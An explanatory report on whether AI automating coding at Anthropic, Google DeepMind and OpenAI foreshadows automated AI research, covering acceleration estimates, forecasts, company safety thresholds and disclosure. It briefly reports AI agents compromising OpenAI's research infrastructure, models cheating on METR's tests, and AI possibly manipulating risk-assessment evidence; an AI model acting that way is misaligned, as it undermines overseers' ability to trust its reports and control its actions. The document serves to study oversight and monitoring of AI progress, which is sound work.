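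Naam, writing in September before METR published data on Anthropic's internal models, also saw no sign of acceleration. METR's finding is stronger evidence against that observation than against the estimate of the loop's strength. The pace of progress could double and then hold steady, or fall again, if ideas became harder to find as quickly as AI got better at finding them. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

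### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind had also automated much of its coding, but its safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. The report found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

Google DeepMind's coding figures look similar to Anthropic's. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes with about that level of AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

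That last figure may explain why progress hadn't noticeably sped up. If an engineer has to keep correcting an agent, it may write nearly all the code and still save only half the engineer's time. When support work is twice as fast, the earlier formulas give an acceleration of about 1.2. A capabilities index could easily fail to show a change that small, especially over a few months.

The comparison suggests that the share of code AI writes is a poor indicator of acceleration. The human time each piece of work still takes matters more. A company could go from 44% to 91% AI-written code with little effect on its pace, then speed up sharply when its engineers no longer had to guide every change.

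In an interview published on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is a much weaker condition than automated AI research. The article doesn't estimate how much this sped up the lab's work.

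The two statements could both be true. AI may have become more useful since the October report, or it may have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. A lab that runs out of easy improvements needs more research effort to maintain the same pace, and its agents could provide that effort without visibly speeding up progress. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but the number of releases doesn't show how much capabilities improved. Alphabet also plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, so any gain is probably due in part to more compute.

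### When the sign and the acceleration arrive together

If automated support work speeds up research, it can't give much warning of the acceleration, because the acceleration begins as soon as researchers get results faster. Anthropic's records fit this. Kwa puts code per person at 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. Under the square-root formulas and Greenblatt's split, these figures imply acceleration factors of about 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5. METR also dates the start of faster progress to October 2025, although it suspects that other factors helped at first.

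Other measures of support automation changed later. In February 2026, Anthropic's models rated Claude as leading less than 1% of the company's research and development. Anyone waiting for AI to lead a substantial share of the work would have seen the warning sign only after progress had begun to speed up.

In April, Anthropic still described its acceleration as well short of a doubling and "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". METR's central estimate is that the acceleration reached about twofold within roughly six months.

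Observers might get a few months' notice because new research takes time to reach a finished model. If agents speed up a team in January and its ideas first go into a model finished in June, a capabilities index won't reflect the change until June. Usage logs could show it in January, but only to people with access to them.

Automation of support work could still be an early warning sign of automated AI research, which also requires AI to take over research judgement. But the acceleration from automated support leaves less time to act on that warning. If progress is twice as fast as before, safeguards that take six months to build have to work for models that would previously have taken a year to arrive.

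## How much warning the sign gives and how far it should move a forecast

Nobody has yet observed the interval between AI taking over engineering and taking over all of AI research. Estimates from forecasting models, company targets and extrapolated trends mostly fall between 4 and 18 months.

### The gap in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario of AI development published in April 2025. One of its supporting papers, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), defines two milestones. A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher does the best human researcher's whole job, with the same advantages in speed and cost. In the scenario, the coder arrives in March 2027 and the researcher five months later, in August.

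To estimate the gap between a superhuman coder and a superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long people would need to get from one to the other without AI's help or more computing power. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, partly because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. If it wasn't, their median estimate was four years, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years.

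They then allowed for AI's help, estimating that a superhuman coder would speed up progress in algorithms and data five times, and a superhuman researcher 25 times. Four years of human progress would take about ten months at five times the speed and two months at 25 times. Their simulation, in which the speed rises from the first to the second, gave a median gap of about four months and a 10% chance of more than 11 months. Four forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a median of nearly seven months.

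The simulation's output depends on these inputs, which are mostly judgements. If automated coding only doubled the pace at first, then in a simple version of the calculation, four years of human progress would take about nine months instead of five months. The square-root formula used earlier for labour and compute gives a speed-up of only 1.8 even when support work takes no time, so the assumed speed-up of five looks high. But Cotra inferred from METR's assessment that Anthropic's algorithmic progress is already two to three times faster than it was, which makes a speed-up of five more plausible.

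### How the forecasters revised it

In December 2025 the same forecasters, now working as the AI Futures Project, published a new model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Its first stage ends with an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff, and the next ends with a superhuman AI researcher. The time between the two depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research judgement is when the coder arrives, and how quickly that judgement improves.

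Kokotajlo's median dates were 2030 for the coder and 2031 for the researcher. The model's dates were each a year earlier, and Kokotajlo used his judgement to make both later. Only some of the model's settings are based on data.

The median dates for two events can be a year apart even when the median gap between the events is longer or shorter. Suppose there are three equally likely futures. In the first, the coder arrives in 2028 and the researcher in 2033. In the second, they arrive in 2030 and 2031, and in the third, both arrive in 2034. The median dates are 2030 and 2033, three years apart, but the median gap is one year. A company that planned for three years of warning would get less in two of the three futures.

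New evidence about coding has so far moved forecasts for both automated coding and broader AI capabilities. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030. Time horizons had grown faster than they expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. Their medians for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier.

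This is how someone who accepts the warning-sign claim should respond to coding progress, but it isn't independent evidence for the claim, because the model already links the two milestones. The same evidence also did little to settle the forecasters' disagreement. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland agreed that the absolute difference between their forecasts had stayed about the same.

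That mid-2026 update relied more on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2, that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and that a company could do without human coders once uplift reached 20. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. If it doubled every three and a half months, it would take 15 months. This calculation estimates when AI could replace human coders, not when it could replace researchers.

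The update also put AI progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and if the rest of the scenario slowed equally, its five-month gap would become nearly seven months. Mowshowitz, however, thinks METR's later estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is several months ahead of the scenario.

Accurate early predictions don't validate the gap. A wiki page called *AI 2027* quotes the blog Astral Codex Ten as saying that the predictions for 2025 mostly extended benchmark trends, while the later ones depend on a more disputed theory of how AI will improve itself.

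### OpenAI's intern and researcher

According to The Information, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in 2025 that the company expected AI to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. These dates are targets, so the 18 months between them come from a plan made before either system existed.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared that it had reached the intern goal. It defines an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is close to a milestone for support work, since a person still supplies the task.

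The definition doesn't include a success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of delegated four-to-eight-hour tasks without human intervention. FutureSearch gave a 43% chance that OpenAI's announcement met a stricter definition, which requires the system to be autonomous. OpenAI reached its target by its own measurements, which is only weak evidence that it will reach a harder one on time.

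The 2028 goal may also fall short of automated AI research. OpenAI describes the planned researcher as working under human supervision, so the company could reach its goal while people still decided what to study. OpenAI could also choose to go more slowly. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

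### Extending Anthropic's task shares

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the trend in Anthropic's ratings of how much research AI does. If the trend continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

The forecast date for Claude leading 95% of the work depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Claude led under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line from 1% to 26% would reach 95% around the end of 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, which rises quickly in the middle and levels off near 100%, would reach 95% in March 2027.

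Even at 95%, Claude would only be leading the work, and people could still request it and approve the results. The fully autonomous share was zero in August, so there was no upward trend to extend. The ratings also combine support work with research judgement, so the roughly six months in Todd's extrapolation don't measure the gap between them. Anthropic also expects its figures to shift if companies coordinate to slow development.

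| Source | From | To | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario | Superhuman coder, March 2027 | Superhuman researcher, August 2027 | 5 months | Scenario informed by a model |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Superhuman researcher | About 4 months | Model with mostly guessed inputs |
| Four FutureSearch forecasters | Superhuman coder | Superhuman researcher | Nearly 7 months | Guesses |
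| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated coder, 2030 | Superhuman researcher, 2031 | About 1 year between medians | Model adjusted by judgement |
| OpenAI | Research intern, September 2026 | Automated researcher, March 2028 | 18 months | Company targets |
| Todd | Claude leads research, mid-2027 | Near-full automation, end of 2027 | About 6 months | Extended trend |

These gaps also start from different events. OpenAI's intern needs human direction, while a superhuman coder outperforms every engineer at the company. The intern should therefore appear earlier and give more warning, even if both forecasts give the same date for automated research.

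### What could shorten or lengthen the gap

Automated engineers could shorten the gap by building the training exercises AI needs to learn research judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest training a model to predict an experiment's result before the experiment runs. They also suggest asking a model whose training data ended six months ago to name the most promising breakthroughs since then. They gave a 25% chance that such exercises would need no more compute than training the automated coder did. In that case, most of the remaining work would be engineering. They thought this would take people about two years, and superhuman coders could do it much faster.

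AI may also have less left to learn by then. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates that the first superhuman coder will have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company. The mid-2026 update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Because of these results, Lifland raised an estimate of how quickly research taste improves, and another forecaster found reason to expect automated coding sooner. So progress in judgement can be evidence about progress in engineering, as well as the reverse.

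The gap would be longer if engineering weren't the main obstacle. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that teaching the missing skills would take substantially more compute, and another 30% that it would require new science, such as a way for models to learn from far less data. They thought each would take people about five years. Their simulation applies the same fivefold speed-up as in the easier cases, which would cut those five years to one. If coders made progress only 1.5 times faster when compute or new science was the obstacle, it would take a little over three years.

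In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research called limited compute the strongest objection to the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself. Davidson was less worried about a shortage of training data, since AI companies can record how their own staff do research. Such records would help with tasks that are hard to score, but only if they include enough good decisions for a model to learn from.

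People can become the bottleneck too, as they did in code review at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model now includes the time needed to retrain AI models with new algorithms, which makes a very short gap between the automated coder and top-expert AI less likely. To allow for delays the forecasting model leaves out, one of the project's forecasters set a minimum gap of six months in a quarter of the simulations.

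All the forecasts in the mid-2026 update assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. But after OpenAI's agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. A longer pause would add directly to the gap.

### What a sign does to a forecast

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028.

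A 20% forecast that AI research will be automated by a given date means that it is automated in 20 of 100 possible worlds and not in the other 80. A common sign that appears in 90% of the first group and 45% of the second would appear in 18 worlds and 36 worlds, or 54 in total. Research is automated in 18 of those 54, so seeing the sign raises the forecast to 33%. A rarer sign that appears in 50% of the first group and 5% of the second would appear in 10 worlds and 4 worlds, so seeing it raises the forecast to 71%.

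| Illustrative sign | Seen if research is soon automated | Seen if it is not | Forecast after seeing it | Forecast if it stays absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 45% | 33% | 4% |
| Rare | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |

How far a sign should move a forecast depends on how much more likely it is to appear if automation is close than if it isn't. The common sign is 2 times as likely to appear, and the rare one is 10 times as likely. A forecaster would learn more from the common sign's absence than from its presence, because it is missing from only two of the 20 worlds where automation is close.

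Signs that tend to appear together can't each count in full. Suppose the rare sign only ever appears where the common one already has. Then the ten and four worlds with the rare sign are the only ones with both, so the forecast after seeing both signs should still be 71%. Multiplying the two ratios would wrongly raise it to 83%. Similarly, if a company announces more AI-written code, more agent runtime and more merged changes in the same month, the three announcements may amount to a single piece of evidence.

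One published forecast has moved about as much as the common sign would suggest. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. A single piece of evidence would justify that change if it were about 2.3 times as likely in worlds where automation arrives by then as in worlds where it doesn't.

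Greenblatt warned that these guesses were unstable. The post also reported much higher expectations for very large software tasks that are easy to check and don't need many new ideas. AI can succeed at these without much research judgement, so there is a good case for updating less on this evidence alone.

### Which signs still carry news

In 2025, AI doing most of the coding would have been important new evidence. Transformer quoted Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, as saying that AI was very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering tasks on its own. Anyone whose doubts about automated research rested on that view should have changed their forecast when coding agents proved it wrong, but not again each time a company reports a higher percentage of coding done by AI.

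| Sign | Position in December 2026 | News still to come |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code | Has occurred at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Almost none |
| AI does multi-day tasks unaided | Has occurred on some tests with clear scores, but not reliably in companies' daily work | Some |
| AI chooses the experiments | Has occurred on problems where people set the goal, but not across a company's research | Most |

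The fact that AI now writes most code is weak evidence about which future is coming. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures that Anthropic considers possible: progress stalls, AI makes companies far more productive while people keep control of the direction, or AI improves itself without people. AI would write nearly all the code in either of the last two. Google DeepMind's experience also shows that AI can write most of a company's code without a measurable acceleration.

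It is harder to predict when agents will be able to do multi-day work. In April, Claude Mythos Preview reached the 16-hour limit of METR's tests, equal to two working days, so those tests may not show clearly when agents can handle longer tasks. In ordinary research, OpenAI's agents still fail at most tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and Udinmwen reports that the company still sees people as central to AI development.

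A rise from 35% to 90% on those tasks, followed by similar success on tasks lasting several days, would therefore be evidence that automated AI research is closer. It might resemble the common sign in the example, because agents could achieve this while people still chose all the research. The evidence would be stronger if the tasks included vague requests and experiments with hidden faults.

AI has also chosen experiments in limited settings. Claude agents designed every experiment on Anthropic's safety problem, but people chose the problem and how to score the results. OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. If a company let AI make most of those decisions for several months and its models improved at least as fast as before, that would be closer to the rare sign.

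AI choosing most of a company's experiments might come only a few weeks before automated research, since little of the research cycle would be left to automate. By contrast, if automated research arrives in March 2028, the spread of AI-written code at Anthropic by May 2026 will have preceded it by 22 months.

A company that needs six months to prepare may therefore have to act on weaker evidence. Suppose safeguards cost a quarter as much as the harm they would prevent if research were automated by the end of 2028. They are worth building once the chance of automation by then passes 25%, so the common sign, which raises the forecast to 33%, is enough to justify them. If the company waited for a forecast of 71%, it would be more confident but might no longer have six months to prepare.

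## Company thresholds and public reporting

To act on weak evidence, a company has to decide in advance which evidence will count, and AI companies do this in safety policies that list the capabilities that should trigger extra precautions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all list automated AI research, but they define it so differently that the same progress could cross one company's threshold and fall well short of another's.

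### Replaced roles and faster progress

Some company thresholds are based on the roles AI could fill, and others on how much faster AI progress has become. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses both criteria. Anthropic will consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubles and the automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

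The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* each set two levels.

| Threshold | Role AI would fill | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All research scientists and research engineers | 2 times |
| OpenAI, "High" | A mid-career research engineer assisting every researcher | None given |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A research scientist better than any human | 5 times, for several months |
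| Google DeepMind | Any Google team that works on improving AI | "Substantially" faster, with no number |

Only OpenAI's lower threshold describes support work. The other thresholds apply when AI can do whole research jobs or has already changed the pace of progress.

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, but whether that crosses a threshold depends on each company's definition. A doubling is right at Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's "Critical" level. Whether it would count at Google DeepMind depends on what the company means by "substantially".

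On the assumptions used earlier, progress would be only about 1.6 times faster even if support work took no time. Anthropic could in principle reach its threshold by automating engineering alone, but a true doubling caused by AI would usually mean that AI was also speeding up research judgement. This threshold therefore gives a later warning than the automation of support work does.

### Why Anthropic changed its wording

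Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two in March 2025, according to its log of policy changes. The lower level, which it no longer has, was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one was a dramatic acceleration. Entry-level researchers mostly carry out projects that someone else has chosen, so the lower level was close to a threshold for support work.

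If Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026 the company decided that the model had not crossed it, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so this precaution no longer depended on its judgement about the threshold.

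Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, which was the company's closest equivalent to a support-work threshold and which its models were approaching at the time. Anthropic notes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds, or ones that are easier to measure.

Anthropic gives a different reason for the rewrite, which is that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy had committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow those recommendations by itself.

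The February rewrite defined acceleration as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which capabilities improve or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace at which capabilities improve.

With equal weights for labour and experiment compute, doubling researchers' productivity makes algorithmic research only about 1.4 times faster. Overall progress speeds up by less, because part of it comes from larger training runs. In Anthropic's March poll, the median respondent already reported producing four times as much as without AI. If the threshold had concerned productivity, that poll would have suggested that the company had passed it.

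Anthropic now illustrates the doubling with numbers. In its example, training compute triples in a normal year and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as useful, for a ninefold gain overall. Two years of this progress in a single year would be an 81-fold gain. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to provide the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

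Under the current policy, the new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic can declare the threshold met when it observes or expects such a doubling, so it does not have to wait for finished models to confirm the doubling.

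### From "very low" risk to a threshold met

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It based its agreement on its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

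Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of staff who used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a better survey and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier notice of progress.

By August, Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company rated the risk from automated research as low. It said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

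METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold, but most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

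Anthropic's view then changed within weeks. Zinner traced it through the documents the company filed before selling shares to the public:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors or users |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
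| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's future progress. On 6 November, Cotra had argued from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The determination does not mean that AI can replace the company's researchers, and Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing all of them.

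Google DeepMind has reported no such crossing. FutureSearch cites the company's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, which lists the automation and acceleration levels as "not reached". In October, FutureSearch estimated about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report a crossing before the end of 2027. That forecast depends on how the company interprets "substantially" and how fast its research goes.

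### What the crossing changes

Anthropic's plans for this threshold focus on security and oversight. The company intends to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, including from its own staff and models. It also plans to run unusually ambitious security projects, test its models' goals more systematically, and publish its findings, subject to outside review. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, seven months before it declared the threshold met.

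None of these plans requires Anthropic to slow down, although it has reserved the right to pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate. As of the 10 November filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

At the end of the month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that it may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If a company produces a new model every ten weeks, a two-week wait would lengthen each cycle by at most a fifth, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If progress had been twice as fast as normal, it would still be at least about 1.7 times as fast.

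### What outsiders would like companies to measure

A threshold shows only whether it has been met, and usually shows this late. Two groups have proposed measures that would track the change as it happens. Toner and colleagues set out indicators in January 2026, in their report on the workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, published their measures in March.

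The CSET indicators fall into three groups: general measures of AI capability, tests of AI research tasks, and signs of automation inside companies. The workshop report separates the tasks of research engineers, such as fixing bugs and building training environments, from those of research scientists, such as interpreting unexpected results and dividing up computing power. If companies reported each indicator separately for the two roles, the results would show how far the automation of research judgement lags behind the automation of support work.

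| Measure | Work it mainly captures | Timing | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability benchmarks | Neither directly | Leading | Anyone with access to the model |
| Tests of AI research tasks | Support work, because most tests cover software engineering | Leading | Companies, and outsiders once they have access |
| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | Whatever the trial covers | Leading | Companies, with much more effort |
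| Staff surveys | Both, mixed together | Lagging | Companies, using surveys that outsiders design |
| How researchers spend their time | Both, separately | Lagging | Companies, using outsiders' tracking software |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Research judgement | Lagging | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments |
| Headcount, computing use and capital's share of spending | Mostly support work, indirectly | Lagging | Companies, with outside estimates of the first two |

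The rows on researchers' time and high-stakes decisions are the most useful for the warning-sign claim. If researchers stopped writing code but still spent most of their week choosing and interpreting experiments, AI would have taken over only support work. If they also stopped making the major decisions, automated research would be close. Chan and colleagues think companies could start recording high-stakes decisions fairly easily, but that recording researchers' time would take somewhat more work.

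Chan and colleagues count tests of research tasks as a leading measure, but Bodkin and colleagues call the same tests lagging. Both can be right, because a test in June gives early notice of work that staff will hand over to the model in September, but comes after the research that produced the model. Companies also use new models internally before release, so outsiders who test only released models get their results even later.

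Some GovAI measures concern oversight rather than automation. They include how often AI systems subvert the research process, what permissions AI systems have, and how many serious defects get past human reviewers. These measures can show whether people still control the research as AI takes over research judgement, but not when that will happen.

### What the public doesn't see

Most of the table requires data that only companies have. Toner and colleagues found that public knowledge of AI research automation depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. Some governments have passed transparency laws for leading AI developers, but these laws do not focus on indicators of research automation. Chan and Huamani (2026) add in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the Trump administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves.

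Voluntary disclosure lets a company choose which measure to report, how to word it and where to publish it. Anthropic's public and private versions of the August estimate were both defensible, but they would have left readers with different impressions. The company declared its threshold met in an amended share prospectus. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

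Outside reviewers only partly solve this. The terms of METR's assessment let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it, but not what the redacted material was. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the problem but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

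That argument has some force, since publishing methods for faster research could speed up the whole industry. But the redacted material included forecasts for future models, and Anthropic based its November determination on what it expected from future models. The public therefore knows that the company met its threshold but cannot check the main reason for that determination.

Chan and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive measures only with auditors or government officials, possibly as industry-wide totals. But totals can hide the most important case, in which one company speeds up sharply while the others don't. If one of four equally weighted companies doubled its pace and the others did not change, the average pace would rise by only 25%. Evaluators inside each company could avoid this problem. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that legislation include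 embedded evaluators and reports that Anthropic has begun working with some.

### Numbers that companies or models can influence

A measure becomes less reliable once a rule depends on it. Suppose a government required extra safeguards whenever people made fewer than half of a company's high-stakes decisions, and people made 40 out of 100. The company could avoid the safeguards by classing 50 routine human approvals as high-stakes. People would then make 90 out of 150, or 60%, although AI controlled as much of the research as before.

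Anthropic's threshold also leaves room for judgement, because the company has to choose a baseline and decide how much of the acceleration came from automation. METR and Tadepalli already disagree about AI's share. A company could emphasise the role of extra compute to avoid crossing the threshold, or might credit its AI to impress investors.

Models can also distort the evidence. Anthropic's figure for how much research Claude leads comes from Claude models' own ratings, and models have cheated on METR's tests. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic warns that by the time AI reaches this threshold, it may be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. A company would then need checks that don't depend on the models it is assessing.

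### Measures without an agreed trigger

A company that reports its automation honestly must still decide what level should prompt it to act. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI have published measures of automation without proposing levels at which they would limit development. If AI leads 26% of research today, nobody has agreed whether a rise to 40%, 70% or 95% should change what a company does.

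A precise trigger can also be hard to apply. The confidence interval for the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2. If the company waits until the whole interval is above 2, it may act very late, but if it acts as soon as the interval includes 2, it may often act when progress has not doubled.

Some researchers doubt that a concrete red line can work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Yet one respondent warned, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of runaway improvement. A limit on the share of AI-written code, for instance, would be easy to check, but Google DeepMind's experience suggests that crossing it might barely affect the pace of research.

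Bodkin and colleagues would use their proposed audits of human understanding as the trigger for action. If a team failed an audit, it would have to stop that research until it fixed the failure, and repeated failures would suspend its right to release anything. This gives a company a clear reason to act without requiring it to decide how much automation is too much. But the audits test whether people understand the research, so a team could pass every audit while AI was months from doing all of the team's work.

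### Combining imperfect measures

Chan and colleagues accept that no single measure tracks automation perfectly, but argue that measures with different weaknesses can compensate for each other. At Google DeepMind, for example, the share of AI-written code was misleading without the share of changes that still needed human guidance. METR could rule out training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration only because it had compute records as well as benchmark scores.

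Combining several measures can reduce both missed cases and false alarms. Suppose a company watches three measures, each of which gives a warning in 80% of cases where automated research is close and in 20% of cases where it is not. If their errors are independent and the company acts when at least two give a warning, it will act in about 90% of cases where automated research is close and about 10% of cases where it is not. Both error rates are about half those of a single measure.

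The benefit of using three measures disappears if they are all wrong for the same reason. Agent runtime, lines of code and spending on agents, for example, might all rise just because a company bought more computing power. A better set might combine a test of research judgement run by outsiders, records of how researchers spend their time, and an audited sample of who made the major decisions, since extra computing power alone would be unlikely to change all three.
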